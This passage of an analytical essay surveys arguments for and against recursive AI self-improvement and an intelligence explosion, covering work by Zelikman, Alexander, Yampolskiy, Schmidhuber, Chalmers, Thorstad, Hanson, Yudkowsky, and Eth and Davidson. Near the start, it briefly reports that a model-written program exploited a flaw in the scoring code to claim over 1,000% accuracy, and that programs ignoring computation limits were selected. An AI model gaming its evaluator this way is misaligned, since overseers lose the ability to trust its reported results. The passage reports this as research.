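| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |
| Satisfying a random set of logical conditions | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Splitting a network so as to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| The hidden rule with no wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |

The improver had therefore learned something more general than how to solve one puzzle. But the researchers picked this improver because it had done well, so the table shows the results of a good run, not an average one.

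Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-3.5's ideas were generally reasonable and creative, but it failed because it implemented them too crudely or incorrectly. It sometimes proposed changes, such as replacing pieces of text at random, that did little harm to a short solution but broke the longer code of the improver. Mixtral's performance declined more gradually, partly because many of its changes were harmless, such as better documentation.

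The original improver scored 65% on the task with GPT-3.5 and 61% with the stronger GPT-4, apparently because GPT-4 more often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-4 was therefore slightly worse at the task to begin with, although it was better at improving the improver. One might see this if design ability and ability at a task are different.

On average, the results look like a threshold between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but the score rose by at least 3% in three of the 25 runs with GPT-3.5 (12%). If that rate is accurate, someone who ran the process 20 times would have about a 92% chance of getting at least one such improvement, and could keep it and discard the rest. The researchers also suggest that a better scaffold and a larger budget might overcome some of a weaker model's limitations. The threshold in this experiment therefore depends on the scaffold, test and budget as well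 as the model.

The experiment is also relevant to the claim that a program must match its programmers. GPT-4 improved on code that capable researchers had written, but they had deliberately kept this original improver simple, so there was plenty left to improve. They report that GPT-4 did not produce better scaffolds than experts build by hand. It could take a first step without being as good as the best human programmers.

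It was a small step, because only the scaffold improved. The language model was GPT-4 throughout, and nothing in the process could have produced GPT-5. The process also needed a score that took little computation and was hard to game. An early version of the scoring code had a flaw, and one of the model's programs exploited it to obtain an accuracy of more than 1,000%. When the researchers didn't enforce limits on computation, programs that ignored the limits scored better, and the improver selected them.

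Even GPT-3.5 is far better at programming than a mouse, since it writes working code in several languages. If it was too weak to improve this scaffold reliably, a system with a mouse's design ability would have had no chance. But the models in this experiment are several generations out of date, and their failure doesn't limit what their successors can do. The experiment is one example of a somewhat stronger system taking a step that a weaker one usually couldn't.

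### The introspection threshold

Researchers have since let language models change more of themselves. Zhang and colleagues sort the later systems by whether they rewrite their own instructions, build up a library of skills, adjust a model's weights, or rewrite their scaffolds as the Self-Taught Optimizer did. The Gödel Agent, for example, rewrites the code that organises its work but not the model that the code calls. The Darwin Gödel Machine keeps an archive of different versions of itself but still depends on outside benchmarks and on criteria that people devised.

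Most of these systems improve quickly at first and then level off. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers, but the answers stop improving after a few rounds. Other researchers found that models without outside feedback often make their reasoning worse when they try to correct it. Zhang and colleagues suspect that all these systems are below a threshold like the one von Neumann proposed.

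In July 2026 they proposed what the threshold might be. Von Neumann's machine can reproduce because it carries a description of its own structure. They argue that a self-improving system similarly needs to be able to simulate its own workings, and they call this ability introspection. In their formal model, a program e reads its own source code and simulates it for at most T steps. An evaluator V scores what happened, and an operator M rewrites the code to produce a successor:

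e′ = M(V(f_T(e)))

Here f_T is the simulator. The successor then does the same to itself, and so on. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved that programs can have this kind of access to their own code. The "introspection threshold conjecture" is that, within this model, a system can keep modifying itself only if the first program in the series has this structure.

Zhang and colleagues prove that a program with the right structure can eventually turn itself into any other program. Conversely, they prove that a self-contained program that can deliberately modify every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a means of interpreting it. They present no new experiments, but conclude from other people's studies that current language models have only "quasi-introspection". For instance, the models have some idea of what they know but predict their own behaviour poorly, and researchers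 disagree about whether a model has any information about itself that an outside observer couldn't work out.

A program can meet the paper's formal requirements without being able to tell a good program from a bad one. One lemma uses such a program, which replaces part of its own code with the next string in a list of all possible strings and accepts every change. Given enough time, it will pass through every program that shares its core, including any superintelligent ones. In practice, it would never finish going through even the strings no longer than Samuel's learning routine. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the right structure doesn't guarantee improvement, which depends on the evaluator and on how the program chooses its changes.

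The evidence from existing systems is also ambiguous. If a system improves for three rounds and then levels off, a minimum ability needed to start improving can't be what stopped it. The cause might be a lack of self-knowledge, a poor test, or the fact that most of these systems leave the underlying model unchanged.

An AI may not need introspection to build a better AI. The theorem about self-description covers a self-contained program that rewrites itself. An AI could instead write a training program for a new model, run it on outside data, and test the result. It would need to know a lot about training, but it wouldn't need a complete description of its own weights, just as human engineers don't need one of their own brains.

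## Attempted proofs that no system can design a better one

A threshold would stop only the designers below it. Some writers have tried to prove the stronger claim that no system, however able, can design a better one. In the earlier notation, this means that R(d) never exceeds d. Such a proof would apply to Einstein as well as to a mouse, so a sceptic who had one wouldn't need to argue from the mouse's limited intelligence.

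A proof applies only to what fits its definitions, so the relevance of each one depends on how it defines "better" and whether real designers satisfy its assumptions.

### Alexander's ordinal measure

In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Alexander (2019) proves a theorem about designers who know exactly what they have built and uses it to argue against an intelligence explosion.

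Alexander models each agent as nothing more than the set of statements it knows, written in a formal language. The statements are all true, the set includes all their logical consequences, and a computer with unlimited time could list them. He compares such an agent to an intelligent system shut in an empty room, with nothing to do but state theorems.

He ranks these agents by ordinals, which continue the counting numbers past infinity. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after all the finite numbers and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Short computer programs can name these ordinals. The program "End" prints nothing and names 0. A program that prints "End" names 1, and a program that prints that program names 2. In general, a program names the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by the programs it prints. A program that runs for ever, printing a name for every finite number,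 therefore names ω.

Jumping to ω takes more insight than adding one more step to the series, and Alexander conjectures that each later jump of this kind requires strictly more intelligence than the last. He defines an agent's intelligence as the smallest ordinal greater than every ordinal it knows a name for.

Now suppose that agent A designs agent B. A knows B's code, so it can write a program that lists everything B knows, and A also knows that everything B asserts is true. Alexander proves that A must then be more intelligent than B. A can write a program that prints every program B knows to be the name of an ordinal. Since A knows that B is right about all of them, A knows that its own program names an ordinal too, and this ordinal is larger than any B can name. For example, if B can name all the finite numbers and nothing larger, B's intelligence is ω. A's program then names ω itself,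 so A's intelligence is at least ω + 1.

B can't use the same method to surpass itself, because it would have to know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Alexander cites an earlier result by Reinhardt that no agent of this kind can know both.

Alexander offers a weaker result to readers who reject his measure of intelligence. There is no endless series of agents in which each knows the next one's code and knows that it is truthful. Each agent would have a lower ordinal rank than the one before, and ordinals cannot decrease forever. They can decrease for a very long time, though. The first step down from ω has to land on a finite number, but that number could be a billion, which leaves a billion more steps. An intelligence explosion needs only a finite number of generations, so this result alone would not prevent one.

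### Building a successor and vouching for it

Both results depend on the designer knowing that its successor is truthful. Alexander argues that a designer who wants an intelligent successor should make sure that it doesn't believe mathematical falsehoods. But a designer can want a truthful successor without knowing that it has built one. Engineers can read every weight in a language model, so they arguably know its code, yet the model makes mathematical mistakes that nobody can list in advance. A million correct answers would be good evidence that the model was reliable, but the theorem requires certainty about every possible statement.

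Neither result applies to a designer that lacks this certainty. Alexander's theorem therefore leaves open whether such a designer can build something better than itself.

The theorem limits what a designer can know about its successors, but it hardly restricts what the designer can make. For example, a program can easily produce an exact copy of itself, which is as intelligent as the original. This would be impossible if every designer had to be more intelligent than its product. By Reinhardt's result, though, the program can't know both its copy's code and that the copy is truthful.

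Alexander's agents also have unlimited time to think. AlphaGo Zero's programmers know its code, so in principle they could work out by hand every move it would make. With unlimited time, they would therefore never lose to it. In practice they lose, because working out a single move would take them thousands of years. Alexander's measure gives no credit for speed, but most people would say that a successor that does in a second what would take its designer thousands of years is the better player.

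Alexander anticipates the objection that a successor can learn from the world after its designer has finished. He replies that the successor has made only finitely many observations at any moment, and that someone could tell the designer what they were. This changes the comparison, because the designer did not have those observations when it wrote the code.

Alexander allows an exception when two systems each write half of a third system's code and keep their halves secret, so that neither knows the whole. He compares this to the Knight-Darwin Law in biology, which rules out an endless chain of organisms that each reproduce asexually. Real designers hardly need the secrecy to escape his theorem, since they already fail its truthfulness condition. Alexander sometimes claims only that an intelligence explosion is not a foregone conclusion, and his theorem doesn't support much more than that.

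### The bound on algorithmic information

*From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) lists many possible obstacles to self-improvement, including an argument that no program can output a program with greater algorithmic complexity than its own.

The algorithmic complexity of a file y, written K(y), is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints it. If a program p with input x prints y, then

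K(y) ≤ K(p, x) + c

Here K(p, x) is the length of the shortest description of the program and its input together, and c is a constant. The proof is that one can describe y by describing p and x and adding an instruction, of length c, to run p on x.

The bound applies to every AI that writes a program. But a better system doesn't have to be more complex, so the bound doesn't prevent an AI from designing one.

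A hypothetical training program teaches a neural network Go by self-play. The program and all the software it needs occupy one megabyte, or 8 million bits. The network has a billion weights of 16 bits each, so its file is 16 billion bits long. The program uses a fixed random seed, a starting number from which the computer calculates all its "random" choices, so every run produces exactly the same network. The program and its software are therefore a complete description of the network, 2,000 times shorter than the network's file.

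| Network | Algorithmic complexity | Play |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | At most about 8 million bits | Hopeless |
| After training | At most about 8 million bits | Better than any human |
| Every weight set by tossing coins | Almost certainly about 16 billion bits | Hopeless |

The same limit on algorithmic complexity applies to the first two networks, but only one of them can play. The third is far more complex than either and has no ability at all. Algorithmic complexity is the length of the shortest description from which a computer could produce a file, however long that would take. Training may take months of computation on thousands of chips without raising this limit, and the trained network then needs only a moment to choose a move.

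The bound also includes the input, so a language model can become more complex than its designers' own program by learning from text. Even a designer with no data could make its successor more complex by tossing coins, though the added complexity would not benefit the successor.

Yampolskiy reports a related result by Mahoney, who considers a program that writes a better program, which writes a better one, and so on. "Better" means scoring higher on a fixed goal. Mahoney proves that the complexity of the nth program grows no faster than the logarithm of n, because the first program and the number n are enough to describe the nth program. For the millionth program, n takes about 20 bits. Yampolskiy infers that such a series could gain very little knowledge in practice.

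That is right in Mahoney's sense of "knowledge". But the training program and the number one million are also enough to describe the millionth version of the Go network. That version has therefore gained at most about 20 bits over the first, yet it has gone from random moves to superhuman play. A series that runs experiments or reads new data takes in information from outside, so the result doesn't limit its knowledge in the same way.

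### The Gödel machine

Alexander's designer had to know that everything its successor asserts is true. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that can change its own code, has a narrower requirement. Before making a change, it must prove that switching to the new code is better than not switching.

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program with two parts. One part deals with the outside world, for example by controlling a robot, and the other searches for proofs. The program also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code and whatever its designers know about the environment. It has a utility function that scores possible futures, for instance by the total reward the machine can expect in its remaining life.

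The searcher generates possible rewrites of the program and tries to prove that making one of them now would give higher utility than carrying on unchanged. Once the searcher finds such a proof, the machine makes the rewrite, which may replace any part of the software, including the searcher.

Schmidhuber proves that every rewrite made this way is globally optimal, in the sense that making it is better than waiting for the searcher to find another. "Carrying on unchanged" includes continuing the search, so the proof that justifies a rewrite already accounts for all later alternatives. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, and the rewrite is optimal only relative to those axioms and the utility function.

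In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the machine starts with a long preparatory calculation that earns no reward, in an environment where pressing a lever always brings one. A short proof shows that the machine should stop calculating and start pressing the lever. The improvement is trivial, but it refutes any claim that a program can never make itself better by any measure.

Useful improvements are much harder to prove. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some truths unprovable, so even with unlimited computing power the machine would have to ignore some changes that would help. With limited power, it also has to ignore changes it can't prove useful in time. Schmidhuber says these limits shouldn't worry us, because if there is no proof that a change is useful, people can't do much about it either. But people can try the change and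 see what happens. Samuel had only game results, not a proof, to show that his checkers program's new weights were better.

Another obstacle is the time needed to find a proof. Schmidhuber's searcher tries short programs that generate proofs and gives each a share of the time that depends on its length. He shows that this method has the best possible order of complexity, meaning that it takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable proof generator, but the constant can be enormous. If the language has ten instructions and the right proof generator is 30 instructions long, the factor is about 10^30. If that generator needs a million steps, a computer that performs 10^18 steps a second could take about 30 billion years to find the proof.

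The axioms are a problem too. Proving that a change to a language model will improve its answers next year would require axioms about what people will ask and which answers will turn out to be right. Someone could instead test the change by giving the old and new versions the same thousand questions. If the old version answers 600 correctly and the new one 700, the difference is very unlikely to be luck. The new version might still be worse at something the questions didn't cover, a risk that a machine that waited for proof would avoid.

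Most builders accept the risk. Zhang and colleagues find that practical systems have replaced Schmidhuber's guarantees with statistical estimates and benchmark scores, though some, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, have kept the Gödel name. The Huxley Gödel Machine estimates how well a version's descendants will do in the long run, and the Red Queen Gödel Machine evolves its evaluators along with the agents they judge. These systems can make mistakes that a true Gödel machine could not, but they do change themselves.

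### Other limits in Yampolskiy's survey

Some of the obstacles Yampolskiy collects are upper limits on what any system can do. Physics limits how much any computer can calculate, communicate and store. Checkers is solved, so nobody can improve on perfect play, and no amount of intelligence will solve certain mathematical problems. Yampolskiy also reports Wiedermann's argument that future machines will solve the same problems people can, only much faster and more reliably, and will remain subject to the same limits of computation.

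A limit on machine intelligence supports the sceptic's case only if it is near the human level. Yampolskiy thinks we are probably very far below these limits, and concludes that a self-improving system that eventually reached them would still look superintelligent to us. Even if Wiedermann is right, a machine that did nearly all human intellectual work much faster and more reliably would arguably be superintelligent.

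Other obstacles concern how a system could check its successor. Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Yampolskiy treats high intelligence as such a property, and sees a problem for any system that searches all possible programs for a better one. Fox (2024) disputes, in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, that Rice's theorem can in general settle such questions about intelligent machines. The theorem also leaves open whether a designer can assess one particular program. Yampolskiy grants that it poses no problem for programs designed for a specific goal, and Schmidhuber adds that a machine with a limited lifetime faces only a limited number of events.

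Yampolskiy notes that designed programs remain hard to compare, because one version may be better at chess and another at poker, and because nobody knows how to test intelligence far above our own. A designer can often avoid the first problem by choosing a particular goal to judge the versions by.

Löb's theorem creates a problem for systems that rely on proof. Yampolskiy explains that a mathematical system can't assert its own soundness without becoming inconsistent, so an AI couldn't prove that a successor with the same principles of reasoning would prove only truths. Human mathematicians can't prove this about themselves either, but they still train students. In the "procrastination paradox", a system may put off a beneficial change forever because it sees no harm in making it later. This requires delay to be harmless, which is rarely true for a system with a deadline or competitors.

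Yampolskiy's "Munchausen obstacle" is that, to improve itself, a system may have to be too complex to understand itself, just as a squirrel can't understand a squirrel's brain. He adds that a system would need all its memory to model itself, leaving no room to record the result. Both arguments assume that a designer must understand or simulate itself completely. Chalmers, answering a similar argument by Igor Aleksander, points out that neither brain emulation nor machine learning requires this. A designer can also run its successor on a second computer.

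A more practical worry is that errors build up. Bugs that do no visible harm may pass from one generation to the next until there are enough of them to spoil the system's judgement of its own successors. This could well end a chain of designers, but it isn't inevitable, since engineers can keep old versions and go back to them.

Yampolskiy also offers a short proof of his own. Suppose a program can't solve problems of difficulty X. If it changes its own code and then solves one, the change was part of solving it. So the original program could solve the problem, which contradicts the assumption.

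The argument uses "can solve" in two senses. The program can't solve the problem with its present code, but it can turn into a program that does. The same reasoning would imply that no child ever learns to read, because a child who will read after a few years of lessons could already read before the first one. If ability includes everything a program could do after rewriting itself, then a modest program that would eventually become a superintelligence counts as superintelligent from the start. But the sceptic wanted to show that the superintelligence would never arrive, which doesn't follow from this definition.

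### Halting detectors and Bringsjord's argument

Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. A partial halting detector gives the right answer for only some programs. A 2024 article in Mind Matters claims that the only way to obtain such a detector is to use a more powerful one. The article concludes that an AI can't build a detector slightly better than its own, and that there will therefore be no runaway series of ever more intelligent systems.

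The claim about detectors is false as it stands. Suppose a detector always answers "stops", "never stops" or "don't know", and its definite answers are never wrong. It must answer "don't know" for some programs that do stop, since otherwise its answers would solve the halting problem. A simple routine can find one of these by running all possible programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and then add it to a list of exceptions. The new detector is right wherever the old one was, and in one more case. The routine can repeat this without end. This is a very slow way to improve and has little to do with intelligence, but the supposed proof ruled it out.

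The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord also argues from the theory of computation, in a commentary that Chalmers answers. A Turing machine is a mathematical model that can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. Bringsjord mainly argues that systems limited to what a Turing machine can compute can never create systems that exceed that limit, so a series that starts from ordinary AI can never reach AI++, Chalmers's term for superintelligence. He also argues that humans already exceed the limit and AI cannot, so AI could never equal us.

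Chalmers replies that the main argument confuses intelligence with computational class. If humans are at the Turing level, then mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein all belong to the same class, despite enormous differences in intelligence. Bringsjord gives no reason to think that any human is near the top of that class, so some Turing machines may be far more intelligent than Einstein.

Chalmers also thinks a Turing-level AI might be able to build something beyond its own level. The theory of computation covers only what a system can create from its own resources and digital inputs and outputs. If nature contains processes that no Turing machine can reproduce, an AI that could observe and manipulate them might use them to build a more powerful machine.

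As for Bringsjord's second argument, Chalmers sees little reason to think that humans are beyond the Turing level. If humans are, and they are part of nature, some natural process makes this possible, and he sees no obvious reason why engineers couldn't use that process in an AI.

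## Whether many small steps can cross the gap

If a designer can sometimes produce something better than itself, the sceptic can defend the third premise only by arguing that the improvements may get smaller with each generation and run out before any successor is superintelligent. The chain of designers would then stall after early progress, as Lenat's Eurisko did.

### Chalmers's argument in full

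Chalmers's argument has three premises. The equivalence premise is that there will be human-level AI. The extension premise is that this will lead to AI+, which is more intelligent than any human. The amplification premise is that AI+ will lead to AI++, or superintelligence. Only the amplification premise needs a long series of designers.

Chalmers's argument for equivalence relies mainly on brain emulation, copying the workings of a brain on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He argues that the brain is a machine, that people will be able to emulate it within centuries, and that the emulation would be intelligent. He also argues from evolution, but gave that argument a secondary role after Shulman and Bostrom's objection.

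The series therefore begins with human-level AI that people have built, not with a mouse. Chalmers allows that a series could in principle begin lower. His examples, given in a footnote, are the Gödel machine, which nobody had implemented, and evolution, which he counts only as an indirect case.

Chalmers argues that extension depends on an extendible method, one that people can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Human reproduction isn't extendible, because people can't easily improve it to have more intelligent children. Emulation isn't either, because a more exact copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the brain. Machine learning probably is, since engineers can improve the algorithm or train for longer. Emulation best supports equivalence but doesn't support extension by itself, though Chalmers expects emulated brains to help people find a method that does.

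Chalmers argues for amplification by mathematical induction. Let AI₁ be the first AI+ and AI₀ its creator, which may be a group of people. Let δ be the difference in intelligence between them. A later system counts as the next in the series only if it is more intelligent than its creator by at least δ. He argues that AI₁ exists and each system in the series can create the next, so the series continues and reaches superintelligence after enough steps of at least δ.

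The proportionality thesis is what makes each domino knock over the next. In the notation used earlier, where R(d) is the best successor that a designer at level d can produce, it amounts to

R(d + δ) ≥ R(d) + δ

AI₀ produced AI₁, so R(AI₀) is at least AI₁. AI₁ is δ more intelligent than AI₀, so its best successor must be at least δ more intelligent than AI₁. The same reasoning applies to that successor.

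The thesis doesn't have to hold for every possible system, or hold forever. If δ is a ratio, so that each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence on some suitable measure, 49 generations are enough. Chalmers also has a version that doesn't require a single measure of intelligence. It requires only some capacity, such as programming ability, for which an increase brings a proportionate increase in the ability to create systems with that capacity. He leaves open whether scientific or social abilities would grow along with programming ability.

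### The gain ratio

The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that Chalmers's series of increases reaches a limit if each increase is exponentially smaller than the one before. Chalmers answered that his definition rules this out, because every step has to be at least δ. That is a fair reply to the formal point, but a sceptic can deny that the designers will keep managing steps of that size.

The author's own example shows how much depends on this. Suppose ability starts at 100, the first generation gains 10, and superintelligence begins at 1,000. Each later gain is k times the previous one, where k is the *gain ratio*.

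| Gain ratio k | After 10 generations | After 50 generations | Ceiling | Generations needed to reach 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Just under 120 | Just under 120 | 120 | Never |
| 0.9 | 165 | 199 | 200 | Never |
| 0.99 | 196 | 495 | 1,100 | 230 |
| 1 | 200 | 600 | None | 90 |
| 1.1 | 259 | 11,739 | None | 25 |

Suppose the first generation adds 10 units of ability, and each later gain is k times the one before. If k = 1, ability grows by 10 units every generation. If k = 1.1, each gain is 10% larger than the last. If k is below 1, the total gain can't exceed 10/(1 − k), which is 20 units for k = 0.5 and 100 for k = 0.9.

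In the row for 0.99, every gain is smaller than the one before, yet the series still passes 1,000, so shrinking gains alone don't prove the sceptic's case. The series would stay below 1,000 only if k were below about 0.989. The size of the first gain matters just as much. If the first generation gained 100 instead of 10, a ratio of 0.9 would give a ceiling of 1,100. The sceptic therefore has to show that the first gain and the ratio are both small compared with the gap, and the mouse example provides neither number.

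Nobody has measured k for AI, and its value would depend on the scale used to measure intelligence. Chalmers points out that if his argument succeeds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of that scale. In the row for k = 1, the gains shrink when measured as percentages of the previous system's ability, from 10% for the first to about 5% for the tenth, but the systems can do the same work whichever scale is used. A claim that the gains will run out should therefore be about particular tasks that no successor will ever manage.

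### How good the evidence for proportionality is

Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind. He imagines a 10% gain leading to one of 5%, then 2.5% and so on, which would leave the last system only about 21% above the first. He thinks it more likely that a 10% gain would bring breakthroughs and a larger gain next time. His evidence is that Alan Turing seems to have been only fairly slightly better at design than an average person, yet his work led to the computer, while the average person's work led to nothing important.

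Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, finds two faults with this argument. Turing worked in the earliest days of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries, so his case doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Chalmers also moves from a claim about design ability to one about intelligence. Thorstad thinks many of Turing's contemporaries were more intelligent than he was but much less able to design intelligent systems. It also isn't obvious that the difference in design ability was small, since Turing's achievements are a reason to think it was large.

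A teacher in the audience at Berkeley once offered Chalmers a parody of Good's argument. Suppose we train a superteacher, who teaches better than any existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so the superteacher could train even better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Few people expect one. A teacher who is 10% better doesn't necessarily produce pupils who teach 10% better, and no teacher can remove the limits of a pupil's brain.

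The comparison with teaching is imperfect, because designers of AI can change the learner, for instance by giving it a larger network. But the parody has the same form as Good's argument, and the parody fails, so that form alone can't establish an explosion. Someone has to find out how quickly the returns to better design fall. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the commentators on his paper concentrated on the proportionality thesis, because he thought his argument might depend largely on it.

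### Why the steps might shrink

Thorstad argues against the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. That would require fast growth that lasts, which he gives several reasons to doubt.

Good ideas become harder to find as research continues. Thorstad compares this to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs approved in the United States, but by the 2000s it produced fewer than one. Research productivity in chip making fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, so chip makers kept to Moore's law, the doubling of transistor numbers every two years, only by spending far more on research. Thorstad thinks artificial researchers would face the same difficulty because it lies in the problem, whoever is working on it.

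A single slow part can also limit progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. An AI might write code in seconds and still have to wait for someone to build a chip factory or a power station. There are physical limits too. Thorstad notes that the transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom.

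Thorstad's last reason is that exponential increases in computing power can bring only linear gains in performance. Thompson and colleagues, whose survey he cites, found this pattern in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil reservoir modelling. From 1972 to 2022 the number of transistors in the best circuits rose about 33 million times, and he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent.

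The chess and Go results are weaker evidence than they look, because the Elo rating is a logarithmic scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores, and a player rated 800 points above should score about a hundred. A program that gains 400 points every few years therefore improves linearly in rating but exponentially in its odds of winning against a fixed opponent. One has to choose which of these measures better represents intelligence, and Thorstad invites his opponents to propose others.

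His case is good evidence against assuming that k stays at or above 1. But he is arguing about speed, and the third premise says that the series never crosses the gap. By his own figures, intelligence that grew by 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. That is too slow for an intelligence explosion, but it still crosses the gap. He also accepts that falling research productivity may not seriously threaten progress that goes only a little beyond current knowledge. His case would support the mouse sceptic only if progress stopped altogether, and only the physical limits on his list clearly imply that it would. He gives no reason to think those limits are close to human ability.

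### Prinz and Hanson

In *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* (Prinz, 2013), the philosopher Jesse Prinz objects that if Chalmers's reasoning were right, a singularity would already have happened. He draws on Nick Bostrom's simulation argument: superintelligent beings could run enormous numbers of simulated worlds, so most minds like ours would be simulated, and we would probably be among them. Prinz suggests that our creators would then destroy us before we could build a superintelligence that threatened them.

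Chalmers replies that superintelligent beings would probably leave most of their simulations running unobserved, perhaps overnight, and collect the statistics afterwards. They could also take precautions against leaks, so they would have little reason to fear us. Prinz adds that disease, war or environmental damage may destroy us first. Chalmers can accept this, because he claims only that superintelligence will come unless something like that prevents it.

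The simulation objection doesn't support the view that the gains run out, because it depends on some earlier civilisation having crossed the gap. Its conclusion is that somebody will stop us from doing the same.

The economist Robin Hanson has nearly the opposite complaint, that Chalmers's conclusion is too weak to be interesting because ordinary trends would produce the same result. IQ scores have been rising by about three points a decade, and culture adds to what people can do together. Chalmers answers that three points a decade comes to 90 points in three centuries, which might produce people more intelligent than anyone alive today but wouldn't make them as superior to us as we are to mice. Hanson believes that cultural growth has already produced a difference that large over the past 100,000 years, but Chalmers sees no reason to expect it to do so again within a few centuries.

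Hanson had set out his picture of progress more fully in 2008, when he and Yudkowsky debated the subject on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky thought that one AI project might improve its own system so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind. Hanson thought this would be very unlike normal innovation, in which most progress comes from many small improvements made by different people in different firms, who buy, copy and adapt one another's work. He thought a single project that had to make all its own improvements would fall behind the economy around it. He also expected useful AI to depend more on a large stock of knowledge and skills, built up piece by piece, than on a few brilliant insights into how minds work.

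Broad progress can be fast. Hanson divides history into three periods, with the economy doubling roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every thousand years under farming and every fifteen years under industry. In 2008 he calculated that after another change on the same scale, the world economy might double in between a week and a month. But he denied that one small group, or one machine, would get all the growth.

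The two men disagreed about who would cross the gap, but neither thought the steps must run out before anyone crossed it. If Hanson is right, the designer is the whole economy, including its AI systems, so it is a mistake to look for the limits of a single mind. His doubts about a lone AI improving itself in a basement support a sceptic's case, but his view of where progress as a whole is going does not.

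### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), written after the debate, Yudkowsky recast his side as a question about the returns on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much extra thinking a system gains each time it works on improving its own thinking. The system might find a better algorithm or design a faster computer, and it can then use the improved thinking to make further improvements.

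He had compared the process to a nuclear chain reaction, in which each splitting atom releases neutrons that may split others. The reaction dies out if each fission causes fewer than one further fission on average, and grows if it causes more than one. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, the average was about 1.0006, and the reaction still doubled about every two minutes. The gain ratio in the example above corresponds to this average, and a value only slightly above 1 would be enough in the long run.

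Yudkowsky answers people who cite history by arguing that almost all of it involves the wrong kind of investment. Chip makers built better computers, but the engineers' brains stayed the same. If the engineers had been programs running on their own chips, each new chip would have given them more time to think about the next one.

Thorstad's figures provide a test of this. From 1971 to 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while the research effort behind each doubling rose eighteenfold, or a little over four doublings. If research effort had grown in proportion to the number of transistors, the industry would have had far more of it than it needed. Progress can therefore accelerate even as research productivity falls, as long as the output of research can itself do research. However, chip makers also need factories, which faster chips don't build.

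Yudkowsky's other main evidence is human evolution. Our ancestors' brains grew to roughly three or four times their original size over a few million years, and he sees no sign that each increase was much harder to get than the last, or brought much less benefit. This is some evidence against a steep fall in returns between the chimp's level and ours. But our ancestors didn't design their children's brains, so human evolution gives no direct evidence about what happens when a mind improves itself or designs its successor. It also gives no evidence about returns above the human level, where a sceptic about human designers expects them to fall.

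### A model with a number in it

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) try to estimate whether this feedback would outweigh diminishing returns. They assume that AI can already do every task in AI research and that the amount of computer hardware then stays fixed, so further progress has to come from software, which includes algorithms, training methods and data.

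In a toy model, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software. The same computers can then run two AI researchers, who together write two papers a month, but the next doubling takes more than two papers.

| Doubling | AI researchers | If each doubling needs 3 times as many papers as the last | If each needs 1.5 times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 papers, 2 months | 2 papers, 2 months |
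| Second | 2 | 6 papers, 3 months | 3 papers, 1.5 months |
| Third | 4 | 18 papers, 4.5 months | 4.5 papers, about 1.1 months |

Progress speeds up if each doubling needs less than twice as many papers as the last, because the number of researchers doubles each time. If each doubling needs three times as many papers, progress slows down. If it needs one and a half times as many, progress speeds up even though ideas are still becoming harder to find, and the model would in theory go through infinitely many doublings in eight months.

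Outside the toy model, Eth and Davidson express this balance as a parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when the total research effort to date doubles once. If r is 1, each doubling takes as long as the one before, which is steady exponential growth. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before (63% as long at r = 3), and they call the result a software intelligence explosion. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer (35% longer at r = 0.7).

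Eth and Davidson's r is easy to confuse with the gain ratio, k. The gain ratio compares the size of one generation's improvement with the size of the previous one, regardless of how long each took. In contrast, r compares progress with the effort behind it, and so determines whether progress speeds up. A constant k below 1 puts a ceiling on ability, but ability can grow without limit when r is constant and between 0 and 1. At r = 0.5, for example, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, so software improves by equal amounts in equal times. A low r would therefore rule out the explosion but would not support the third premise.

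Estimates of r come from past progress by human researchers. For image recognition, the research group Epoch compared gains in training efficiency with growth in the number of researchers, and its central estimate was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. Its central estimate for computer chess was 0.8. Eth and Davidson raise these figures to account for improvements the comparisons leave out, such as better ways of using a model after its main training, and arrive at a range of about 1 to 4.

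They lower their estimate again because hardware was growing throughout the period the data cover. More computers let researchers run more experiments, and some of the apparent progress in software may have depended on those experiments. With hardware fixed, their best guess is about 0.5 to 2, and they put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%. The range includes values below and above 1, so it doesn't settle whether progress would speed up. Each adjustment is also a judgement rather than a measurement, and could be wrong by enough to change the answer.

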